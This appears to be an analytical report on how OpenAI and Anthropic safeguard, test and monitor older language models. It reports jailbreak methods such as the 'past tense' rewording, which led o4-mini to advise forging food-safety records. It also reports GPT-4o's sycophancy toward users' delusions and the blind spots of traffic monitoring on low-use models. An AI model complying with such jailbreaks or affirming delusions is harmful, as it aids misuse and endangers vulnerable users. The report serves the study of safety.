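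There was a fair reason not to give every model the stricter version. Anthropic had made Fable's classifiers broad and hard to evade so that it could launch the model sooner, and it admitted that they flagged harmless requests. Anthropic's apps used Opus 4.8 to answer the requests that those classifiers blocked. If Opus 4.8 had refused the same requests, security researchers with legitimate questions could not have got answers from either model.

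The safeguards on Opus 4.6 are harder for customers to understand. When Anthropic released the model in February 2026, it announced new cyber safeguards that included "blocking traffic we detect as malicious". Four months later it described the model as having no blocking safeguards. Anthropic may have meant that the February measures act on suspicious accounts afterwards, while the later ones stop individual requests. Someone who had read only the February announcement would probably have expected more protection than the model had.

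### Filters run by cloud platforms

Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where requests can pass through the cloud company's own filters as well. Like other classifiers that read only text, these filters can work with both old and new models.

Whether a filter covers an older model depends more on who turns it on than on the model's age. Microsoft's filter screens prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It runs by default on the OpenAI models that Azure hosts, though customers can adjust it. Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock Guardrails, works only for developers who set it up, so an old model on Bedrock may be well filtered in one firm's product and unfiltered in another's. Google's Gemini API lets developers choose how strictly to block several kinds of harmful content.

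Broad categories like these are also a poor match for the failings that made GPT-4o notorious. If a model tells someone that they have uncovered the secret structure of the universe, a filter for hate, sex, violence and self-harm would let the answer through.

### Why developers exempt older models

Developers usually start from a specific disaster, such as a novice making a biological weapon. They test whether a model would make that disaster significantly more likely, and add the costly safeguards only if the model reaches a threshold or comes too close to it. Older models tend to be less capable, so they tend to fall below the threshold.

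Anthropic used this reasoning to conclude that Haiku 4.5 didn't need ASL-3 protections. In most categories, the model scored below Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had already released under ASL-2. In one evaluation, it did slightly better than Sonnet 4 but still clearly worse than the models with ASL-3 protections.

A model below the threshold can still help an attacker somewhat. Anthropic ran a trial in which participants planned how to acquire biological weapons, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude with its safeguards removed.

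| Help available | Average score |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 |

Participants with Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high as those without an AI model, and those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic gave only Opus 4 the ASL-3 protections. The margins of error are wide enough that Sonnet 4's apparent benefit could be partly due to chance, but risk is still a matter of degree on both sides of the ASL-3 threshold.

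A threshold is still reasonable, because every classifier blocks some students and researchers by mistake, and it prevents little harm if the model could barely help an attacker. The argument is weaker now that Anthropic has cut the computing overhead to about 1%. OpenAI's decision to monitor o3 also shows that a company can protect a model below its threshold.

Timing is a more serious weakness, because developers usually measure a model's capabilities around its release, but customers may use the model for years afterwards. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the models' abilities, because better prompts, further training or new software around a model could bring out more. An old model can therefore become more dangerous even if its weights don't change. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish risk reports covering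 all its deployed models, which at least gives it a regular occasion to reconsider old exemptions.

Capability is the wrong measure for the harms associated with GPT-4o. The model didn't need expert knowledge to endorse a user's delusions, and its more capable successors endorsed them much less often. A policy based only on capability thresholds will therefore exempt a model like GPT-4o, however much it harms vulnerable people.

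### Coverage of older models, safeguard by safeguard

The dates are those on which the company introduced the safeguard or, where the table indicates it, described its coverage.

| Safeguard | Date | Older models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety router | September 2025 | GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini in the API | Unclear. OpenAI announced it for ChatGPT |
| OpenAI's age prediction | January 2026 | GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini in the API | Not mentioned. It works on ChatGPT accounts |
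| OpenAI's first biology monitor | April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Covered at launch |
| OpenAI's first biology monitor | April 2025 | GPT-4o, text | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor and API penalties | Described August 2025 | GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini | Not mentioned. OpenAI describes them for GPT-5 |
| OpenAI's extra cyber safeguards in the API | Described November 2026 | o3 and o4-mini | Excluded, because they fall below the High threshold |
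| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | From May 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Covered |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | Excluded at release |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | May 2025 | Opus 3 | Excluded at release, under ASL-2. Later additions unclear |
| Anthropic's blocking cyber safeguards | Described June 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Excluded |
| Anthropic's blocking cyber safeguards | Described June 2026 | Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Covered, but by a weaker version than Fable 5's |

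## Do developers keep testing models that newer ones have replaced?

Developers do keep testing models that newer ones have replaced, but mostly to compare the old with the new. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested models that already had successors, and some of those tests exposed weaknesses. There is much less public evidence that either company has people attack old models to find and fix their flaws.

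Testing after launch takes four forms, which differ in what they can reveal about an old model.

| Kind of testing | What happens | What it can reveal about a model whose weights no longer change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | The company runs a stored list of prompts and scores the answers | Nothing new, unless the test or the safeguards around the model have changed |
| Fresh adversarial testing | People or an automated attacker try new approaches and adapt them to the model's answers | Weaknesses nobody knew about |
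| Monitoring of live traffic | Classifiers scan real conversations and flag some of them | New kinds of misuse, if the classifiers recognise them |
| Outside evaluation | A government institute, another company or independent researchers run their own tests | Weaknesses the developer didn't look for or didn't publish |

A frozen snapshot gets roughly the same score on repeats of the same test, so rerunning a 2024 test on a 2024 snapshot can't show how the model handles a jailbreak invented in 2026. The important question about published scores is whether developers run new tests on old models.

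### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* went online on 14 May 2025, about two weeks after the company withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI already published a system card, or safety report, with each major model, but that card describes the model as it was at launch. On the new page, OpenAI promised to share results "on an ongoing basis" and to update them periodically. Engadget pointed out in *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* that OpenAI would still run the tests itself and choose what to publish.

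OpenAI's safety hub included replaced models at first. eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025) mentions results for GPT-4 Turbo, which GPT-4o had succeeded a year earlier, and for two 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o. Most models scored about 0.99 out of 1 for declining plainly harmful requests, but these three scored slightly lower.

The jailbreak scores varied much more, from 0.23 to 0.85 on StrongREJECT, an academic set of common attacks, and from 0.90 to 1.00 on jailbreaks collected from human testers. OpenAI scored StrongREJECT only on the most harmful tenth of attack techniques for each question. If a model completely resists 18 of 20 disguised versions of a question and completely fails on the other two, its average score is 0.9, but its score on the worst tenth is 0. The difference between the two sets of scores therefore doesn't support eWEEK's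 conclusion that the models were generally robust against manual attacks and weaker against automated ones. The human-written prompts were also a stored list, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model would resist a person who keeps trying until something works.

OpenAI revised the hub at least once. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an outside tutorial, describes a section of the hub on "Production Benchmarks", which are harder tests with long conversations. OpenAI introduced these tests with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, two months after the hub opened. The tutorial doesn't name any models or date the results, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI ran the harder tests on GPT-4 Turbo or the old GPT-4o snapshots.

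By 2026 OpenAI was publishing its safety results on another site, *Deployment safety*, which it says covers "how deployed models perform in evaluations". In November 2026 the site listed eight recent updates, all about new products or changes to current ones. They included system cards for GPT-6 Cyber and ChatGPT Images 2.6 and notes on October changes to GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI still edits some older pages. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an edit to the GPT-5 system card in September 2026, thirteen months after the model's release. OpenAI had rearranged some links but had not changed the safety assessment.

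### Why a baseline gets results but no repairs

OpenAI has continued to test old models when it needs a baseline for a new one. The GPT-5 system card compared the fast chat model with GPT-4o and the reasoning model with o3. OpenAI used the latest versions of the older models, so the results were current, and it warned that scores might differ from those it had published at launch. But the results didn't cover the dated GPT-4o snapshots that some API customers were still using.

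On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5's chat model did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about illegal activity, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. It was also worse at following its developer's instructions over a user's. OpenAI promised to fix these regressions. It later reported that, between the 15 August and 3 October versions, the share of acceptable answers rose from 78.5% to 91.0% for sexual exploitation, but only from 78.0% to 79.1% for threatening hate speech.

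The same comparison showed weaknesses in GPT-4o, including sycophancy, but OpenAI did not promise to fix them. A company tests a new model to decide whether to release it and what to work on next, so poor results are a problem for the team preparing it. Poor results for the old model make the new one look better, and the obvious remedy is to move users to the new one. That plan was reasonable on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI was removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but it was no longer adequate once GPT-4o returned a few days later.

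A model doesn't remain the baseline for long. In October 2025, OpenAI ran its new distress tests on the August version of GPT-5 but published no scores for GPT-4o. By March 2026 it was comparing GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.2 Thinking, and in May it used GPT-5.3 Instant as the baseline for GPT-5.5 Instant. Each model therefore tends to get one more round of published tests when its successor arrives, and few after that.

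Companies also retire tests. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing its standard test of disallowed requests because recent models answered nearly all of it correctly, so it no longer distinguished between them. Retiring the test is sensible for measuring progress, but an old model with scores only on that test can't be compared with new models until somebody pays to run the replacement test on it and check the results.

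Sometimes the baseline is a model that many people still use. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models on 6 August 2026, Codex (its coding tool) and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) labels the versions by month, so readers can tell which results apply to which product.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

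In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported the results beside those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around the models, so the results reflect the models' own behaviour more than what customers would have seen.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the specialised reasoning model o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 behaved best, and none of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

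OpenAI's jailbreak test gave a similar result. The company disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding distracting instructions. The four reasoning models, two from each company, mostly resisted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak, especially with the "past tense" attack, which turns a request for help into a question about history.

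Putting a harmful request in the past tense is a simple enough trick that someone could stumble on it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a restaurant owner wants to hide filthy conditions from a health inspector and forge the paperwork. When the request was reworded as a question about how restaurant owners used to do this, o4-mini gave detailed advice on back-dating temperature logs and tampering with meters. Other reasoning models resisted the trick, but it worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

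OpenAI's automated grader made many mistakes, particularly when a model steered a request somewhere harmless instead of refusing it. After checking many answers by hand, OpenAI's staff concluded that these mistakes explained most of the small gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. Even allowing for them, OpenAI called the weakness of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "extremely clear".

These four OpenAI models were running ChatGPT when they were tested. GPT-5 came out three weeks before the companies published their findings on 27 August, so the published results covered older models. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's findings on misuse by pointing to the improvements in GPT-5. It announced no corresponding work on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, though it continued to offer both in ChatGPT until February 2026 and kept them in the API after that.

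Another part of OpenAI's exercise shows why replaying old attacks can't replace human testers. OpenAI took long conversations in which people had coaxed particular models into breaking their instructions, and replayed the user messages word for word to the other models. If a model gave an unexpected answer, the next message stayed the same, whereas a person would have changed tactics. OpenAI warned that the other models might have vulnerabilities that this method didn't test.

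Anthropic has used a more adaptive method on older models: an automated agent that could change its approach when a model refused. The agent attacked Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, and it also attacked Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. This is the clearest case of a developer running new attacks on models it had already superseded. Here too, Anthropic published the older models' results to show how much better Fable 5's safeguards were.

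### What monitoring caught in o4-mini

Monitoring can catch problems that nobody thought to test for. On 6 June 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot after its automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

OpenAI didn't say what the flagged content was or how large the increase was, but the episode shows how useful monitoring can be. A change meant to improve the length of answers doesn't sound dangerous, and whatever tests OpenAI ran before releasing the snapshot didn't stop it. Evidence of the problem came from real use within days, and OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the earlier version.

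This doesn't prove that OpenAI watches its old models as closely as its current ones. o4-mini was less than two months old at the time, and its successor, GPT-5's small reasoning model, didn't arrive until August. The alarm also worked by detecting a change, so it would miss a snapshot that has always reinforced delusions, because those conversations are already part of the normal level of traffic.

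Monitoring also becomes less sensitive as people leave a model. As an invented example, suppose classifiers normally flag 40 of every 100,000 answers, and a newly popular jailbreak raises that to 60. On a model that gives a million answers a day, daily flags rise from 400 to 600. Chance typically moves a count of 400 by about 20, its square root, so the developer would see the problem within a day. On an old model that gives 10,000 answers a day, flags rise from 4 to 6, while chance moves the count by about 2. The developer would need a week or two of data to be reasonably sure that the rate had changed. Any developer that looks at each model separately will have this difficulty. Pooling traffic from several models can reduce it, since a new jailbreak often works on more than one.

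### Who else tests old models?

Outside evaluators mostly see a model before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes early access to o3. The US institute tested the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The UK institute tested those too, along with chemistry, the model's ability to act on its own and an early version of the safeguards. Three private organisations, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, examined other risks.

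OpenAI followed a similar timetable with GPT-4o. In its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company said that outside testers attacked successive versions of the model for several months before deployment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of "frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. This focus makes sense because there are few skilled testers, and they can do the most good before millions of people have access. However, a model that has been overtaken is no longer at the frontier, even if it still has hundreds of thousands of users.

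Evaluators can test a model quickly once they have access. Xander Davies of the UK institute wrote on 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, that his team had needed a few hours to build a jailbreak that worked on single questions. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), after two more days of work the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. A few days of similar work on an old model might reveal many weaknesses, particularly if the testers used techniques they had learned on the new one.

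Independent researchers have done some of the testing that developers haven't. In 2026, *DelusionEval* tested a November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o alongside GPT-5.4, and other academics also used the API to study GPT-4o after it had stopped being ChatGPT's main model. The researchers chose GPT-4o because people had come to harm while using it, which is a better reason to test a model than the release of a successor. They can publish their findings, but they can't add a classifier or warn the model's users, and they can no longer test the model once the company shuts down the endpoint.

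Bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, could direct more of this effort at old models, but the programmes companies announce tend to be for new ones. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. That description doesn't cover a jailbreak that works only on Opus 4.6. Older models may still benefit indirectly, because an attack reported against Fable 5 can help Anthropic train classifiers that also run on other Claude models.

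The way companies rank jailbreaks may push old models further down the queue. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
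- how easily somebody can find it

A jailbreak of an old model will usually score low on the first criterion, because newer and sometimes freely available models can already do the same things. It may score high on the last two, since people have had years to refine the attack and post it online. Anthropic hasn't said how it would weigh the four scores, so it isn't clear how an easy, well-known attack on a weak model would rank. The scheme is also about cyberattacks, and it has no obvious place for a model that encourages someone to stop taking their medication.

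Anthropic has promised to publish regular risk reports on all its deployed models, which could bring some outside attention to older ones by giving reviewers something to check after launch. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report from Anthropic on the risk of sabotage. Such a review can find weak arguments and missing evidence, but it won't find new jailbreaks unless it includes new tests of each model.

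### What checks come before a return to service?

A company has an unusually good chance to test a model after withdrawing it, because nobody is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic used that chance very differently.

| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why it left | OpenAI wanted a simpler menu | The US government restricted access over a jailbreak |
| Time away | Up to three days | 19 days |
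| Change to safeguards before its return | None announced | A new classifier |
| Testing before its return | None announced | By Anthropic and a US government centre |

OpenAI's release notes have no entry for GPT-4o's return, and so describe no safety check for it. The company did have recent test results, because it had just used GPT-4o as the baseline for GPT-5. In early trials on real ChatGPT traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's chat model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, who, if these preliminary figures are right, had been getting sycophantic answers from it about four times as often as from GPT-5's chat model.

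Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Early press reports linked the order to the UK institute's jailbreak. Anthropic later said the order followed a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

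Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government, then trained a classifier to recognise the technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests in ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong", but the company is the only source for that assessment.

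The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to "analyze and approve" the model. Fortune (2026) reported that he also spoke of the model's "alignment" with American interests, so the approval was not purely a technical judgement.

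The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest and most valuable model, it had one well-defined flaw, and the company couldn't sell it until the government was satisfied. GPT-4o's problems were spread across millions of conversations and were much harder to block with a classifier, and customers were demanding the model back immediately. But OpenAI could still have tested GPT-4o properly after restoring it, in the months before its final retirement.

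To judge how serious the jailbreak was, Anthropic also tested whether weaker models, including older ones, could do what Fable 5 had done. All eight could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic took this as evidence that the jailbreak had unlocked no special capability, which is a fair argument for restoring Fable 5. The company announced no new safeguards for the older Claude models.

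Requests that the new classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had just shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. Anthropic says these were routine defensive tasks, which Fable 5's deliberately broad classifiers block as a precaution. That makes sense as long as Opus 4.8 can't do the dangerous work. Anthropic has more reason than before to keep testing Opus 4.8, because it now receives the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag as most suspicious.

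## Are older models easier to misuse, and does their weakness make up for it?

Older models are often easier to jailbreak than their replacements, but a model's size and the defences around it seem to matter at least as much as its age. When someone wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack, an older model's limited ability to help can make up for its poorer refusals. This limited ability doesn't protect against harms that require no expertise, such as the delusions that GPT-4o encouraged.

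### One jailbreak, five models

NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025) describes how reporters used a single jailbreak on several OpenAI models to get hundreds of answers about explosives and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | Released | How often the jailbreak worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 20 attempts |
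| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 49% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download | August 2025 | 97.2% (243 of 250 attempts) |

OpenAI still offered o4-mini in ChatGPT, where some people preferred it. Many others got GPT-5-mini automatically when they used up their GPT-5 messages. Free users reached that limit after ten messages in five hours.

NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI, which in August had invited reports of vulnerabilities. The company replied that such requests broke its rules and that it was constantly refining its models. When the article came out, the jailbreak still seemed to work on several of those models, so NBC News kept the jailbreak's wording secret.

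NBC News didn't break down its results by subject, so the 93% doesn't show how well o4-mini's biology monitor worked.

### How o4-mini could score 0.99 at launch

In April 2025 OpenAI scored o4-mini at 0.99 out of 1 for resisting jailbreaks collected from human testers and 0.96 on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak test. Six months later, a single jailbreak succeeded against the model 93% of the time.

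Both results can be right. OpenAI said its tests measured resistance to "known jailbreaks", meaning the ones testers had collected by April. People keep inventing new ones, so launch scores tend to become too optimistic as a model ages.

A model can also have a high average score despite being very vulnerable to one of the tested attacks. Suppose 99 of 100 jailbreaks never work and one works 93% of the time. The model's score would be (99 + 0.07) ÷ 100, or about 0.99, but someone who wants to misuse it will use the jailbreak that works. Even on the safety hub's stricter measure, which counts only the most successful tenth of attacks, the model would score about 0.91.

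### Is age the cause?

GPT-5 refused the jailbreak twenty times in a row, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If the jailbreak worked with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of twenty straight refusals would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. GPT-5 was still much more resistant than GPT-5-mini. At GPT-5-mini's failure rate of 49%, only about one in 700,000 sets of twenty attempts would be all refusals.

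Age can't explain that difference, because OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together. GPT-5-mini is the faster and cheaper model, and small models may learn less from safety training. The two downloadable models were also only two months old, yet they failed slightly more often than o4-mini.

The test's best evidence that age matters is the drop from 93% for o4-mini to 49% for GPT-5-mini, because both are small reasoning models and one replaced the other. NBC News didn't test o3, the larger model released with o4-mini, which would have helped separate the effect of age from that of size. It did try the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, and all of them refused. Meta's newest Llama models were from April 2025, the same month as o4-mini, so a model of that age could resist this jailbreak. The models that refused may still be vulnerable to others.

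OpenAI's launch tests also compared o3 and o4-mini with o1, a reasoning model from the previous generation. The scores are the share of acceptable answers.

| Test | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected from human testers | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Difficult requests for self-harm instructions | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difficult requests for threatening hate speech | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
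| Adversarial requests to identify a person in a photo | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The newer models did much better on self-harm and photos but worse on threatening hate speech, and they barely improved on known jailbreaks. A customer who moved from o1 to o4-mini would have had better protection against some kinds of misuse but weaker protection against others.

Outside testers have found a much larger gap between models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness to get the older system to answer dangerous biology questions reliably. Doing the same with the newer one took more than seven hours and a new attack, roughly forty times the effort.

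The UK government described this as progress "between model generations", which suggests that one model replaced the other. The Institute didn't name the two systems or say that they came from the same company, so part of the gap could be a difference between developers.

The Institute links the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as real-time classifiers, and to companies working harder to find and fix jailbreaks. It did not find that more capable models were automatically better protected. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097). Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

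According to the Institute, how easily a model can be misused usually depends on how much the company spends on defences and which systems it chooses to protect. If so, old models are probably easier to misuse mainly because companies seldom give their best defences to them.

Anthropic's tests fit that explanation. In June 2026 an outside partner sent Claude Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of the single-message requests and was the most robust the partner had tested, ahead of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The older models did worse partly because Anthropic considered them less dangerous and so gave them less strict classifiers than Fable 5.

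### What a weaker model can do once it stops refusing

The harm a successful jailbreak can do depends on the answer it produces. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC News. Individual steps often seemed correct, but they appeared to come from different sources and probably wouldn't have worked together.

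The expected harm from a single attempt is the chance that the refusal fails multiplied by the harm the answer enables. In the NBC News figures, the jailbreak worked on o4-mini 93% of the time and on GPT-5 at most about 14% of the time. Against that jailbreak, o4-mini would be the safer model only if its answers enabled less than roughly 15% as much harm as GPT-5's (0.14 ÷ 0.93). If GPT-5's true failure rate was lower, that threshold would be lower too.

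That calculation applies to someone who tries once and gives up. If a model fails to refuse 14% of the time, an attacker who tries twenty times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. If a skilled attacker can eventually get past either model's refusals, the more knowledgeable model is more dangerous. Developers who fear a few determined people seeking weapons therefore have reason to give capability more weight than refusal rates. Refusal rates matter more when the likely misuser is impulsive or easily discouraged.

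This argument for old models will weaken with time, because the models that companies now call old were recently among the best. The Institute first saw models write workable plans for difficult laboratory procedures in late 2024. The first GPT-4o snapshot came out before that, in May 2024, but o4-mini came out afterward. By the same reasoning, users will be able to get far more dangerous knowledge from the models that companies replace in 2027 than they could from GPT-4o.

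The Institute's findings also suggest how much an old model can gain from better software. It compared the results of bare models on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, with those of agents, which add tools and a way of breaking up tasks. Historically, the best agent built on the previous generation of models had outperformed the newest model with only basic tools, although the gap had recently narrowed.

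On the other hand, an attacker may not need the old model. The Institute puts the best downloadable models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites an international safety report's estimate of less than a year. Users can cheaply remove the refusals from downloadable models, so someone who can run one gains little from jailbreaking a two-year-old closed model. This is a good reason to worry less about old models as a source of weapons expertise. It is less reassuring about people who already have a ChatGPT account but lack the skill or equipment to run their own model.

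### Sending dangerous requests to an older model

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built products around the idea that a weaker model is safer. When a classifier flags a request to the newest model, an older one answers instead.

| Period | Model the user chose | Subject of the request | Model that answers instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Sonnet 4, if the user wants to continue |
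| Spring 2026 | Newer models in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Cyberattacks | GPT-5.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyberattacks, biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Cyberattacks | GPT-5.2 |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 |
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Biology and chemistry | Opus 5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Cyberattacks | Opus 4.8 |
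| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology | Opus 5 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* says that users whose chats were interrupted by the classifiers could continue with Sonnet 4, "a model that poses a lower CBRN [chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear] risk". That risk was probably not zero, given Sonnet 4's results in Anthropic's trial on planning biological weapons.

Refusing a flagged request would be safer than passing it to any model, but Anthropic offered the older model because many flagged requests are harmless. Its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that the classifiers could flag even the long codes programmers use to identify software changes. For a programmer whose harmless request is flagged, an answer from Sonnet 4 is much better than an error message.

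OpenAI took a similar approach in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among the safeguards. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for developers, identifies that model as GPT-5.2. Codex shows a notice when it switches. If an account keeps triggering the classifiers, Codex can send all its requests to GPT-5.2 for a time.

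GPT-5.2 may not have been much weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex at first. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of fifteen simulated attacks on computer networks and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 47%. However, OpenAI gave no results for GPT-5.2 Thinking in four of the simulations, and the 47% effectively counts those as failures. In the eleven with results for both models, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in ten and GPT-5.2 Thinking in seven.

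Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found even less of a gap. Its figures are average success rates.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 53% |

Irregular ran the two models with different software, so the comparison isn't exact. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold and was treating it as High as a precaution. Still, if GPT-5.2 Thinking was the fallback, diverting a hacker to it in February 2026 may have achieved very little.

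The gap should have grown as OpenAI released stronger models. Vaughan (2026) reported in July that Codex was still diverting high-risk requests from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2. OpenAI, however, names GPT-5.6 Luna as the less capable model on which users may retry a flagged GPT-5.6 request. Luna belongs to the same generation as Sol, so OpenAI evidently wanted a weaker model but didn't need an older one.

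Anthropic's 2026 arrangements are the most elaborate, and it has explained its reasons in more detail. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because beneficial and harmful research can look alike. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere, and that Opus 5 could give much less.

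Anthropic now chooses the fallback model by subject. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, but requests about offensive hacking go to the older Opus 4.8. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* suggests that this is because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers, which also send risky requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic is therefore keeping Opus 4.8 in service partly because it is less capable than its successors.

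This gives the public a strong model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with looser ones. Only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use a strong model with looser safeguards. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's cyber and biology safeguards.

### Harm that takes no expertise

Sending people to a weaker model can make emotional harm worse. GPT-4o could encourage a delusion just by writing fluently and agreeing readily. The harm came from ordinary conversations in which nobody was trying to make the model misbehave, and most users didn't have to get past a refusal.

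OpenAI switched users to newer models for one risk and to an older model for another. ChatGPT's safety router sent distressed users from GPT-4o to newer models, while Codex sent suspected hackers from newer models to GPT-5.2. Both choices make sense, because the newer models were better trained to handle distress and GPT-5.2 was less capable of helping with hacking.

The two aims conflict when a single conversation involves both dangers. A frightened man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him with a nerve agent might ask Claude how it would enter his flat and what it would do to him. A weapons classifier might reasonably flag those questions and pass him to an older model. That reduces the small risk of helping him plan an attack, but the older model may be more likely to agree with his delusion.

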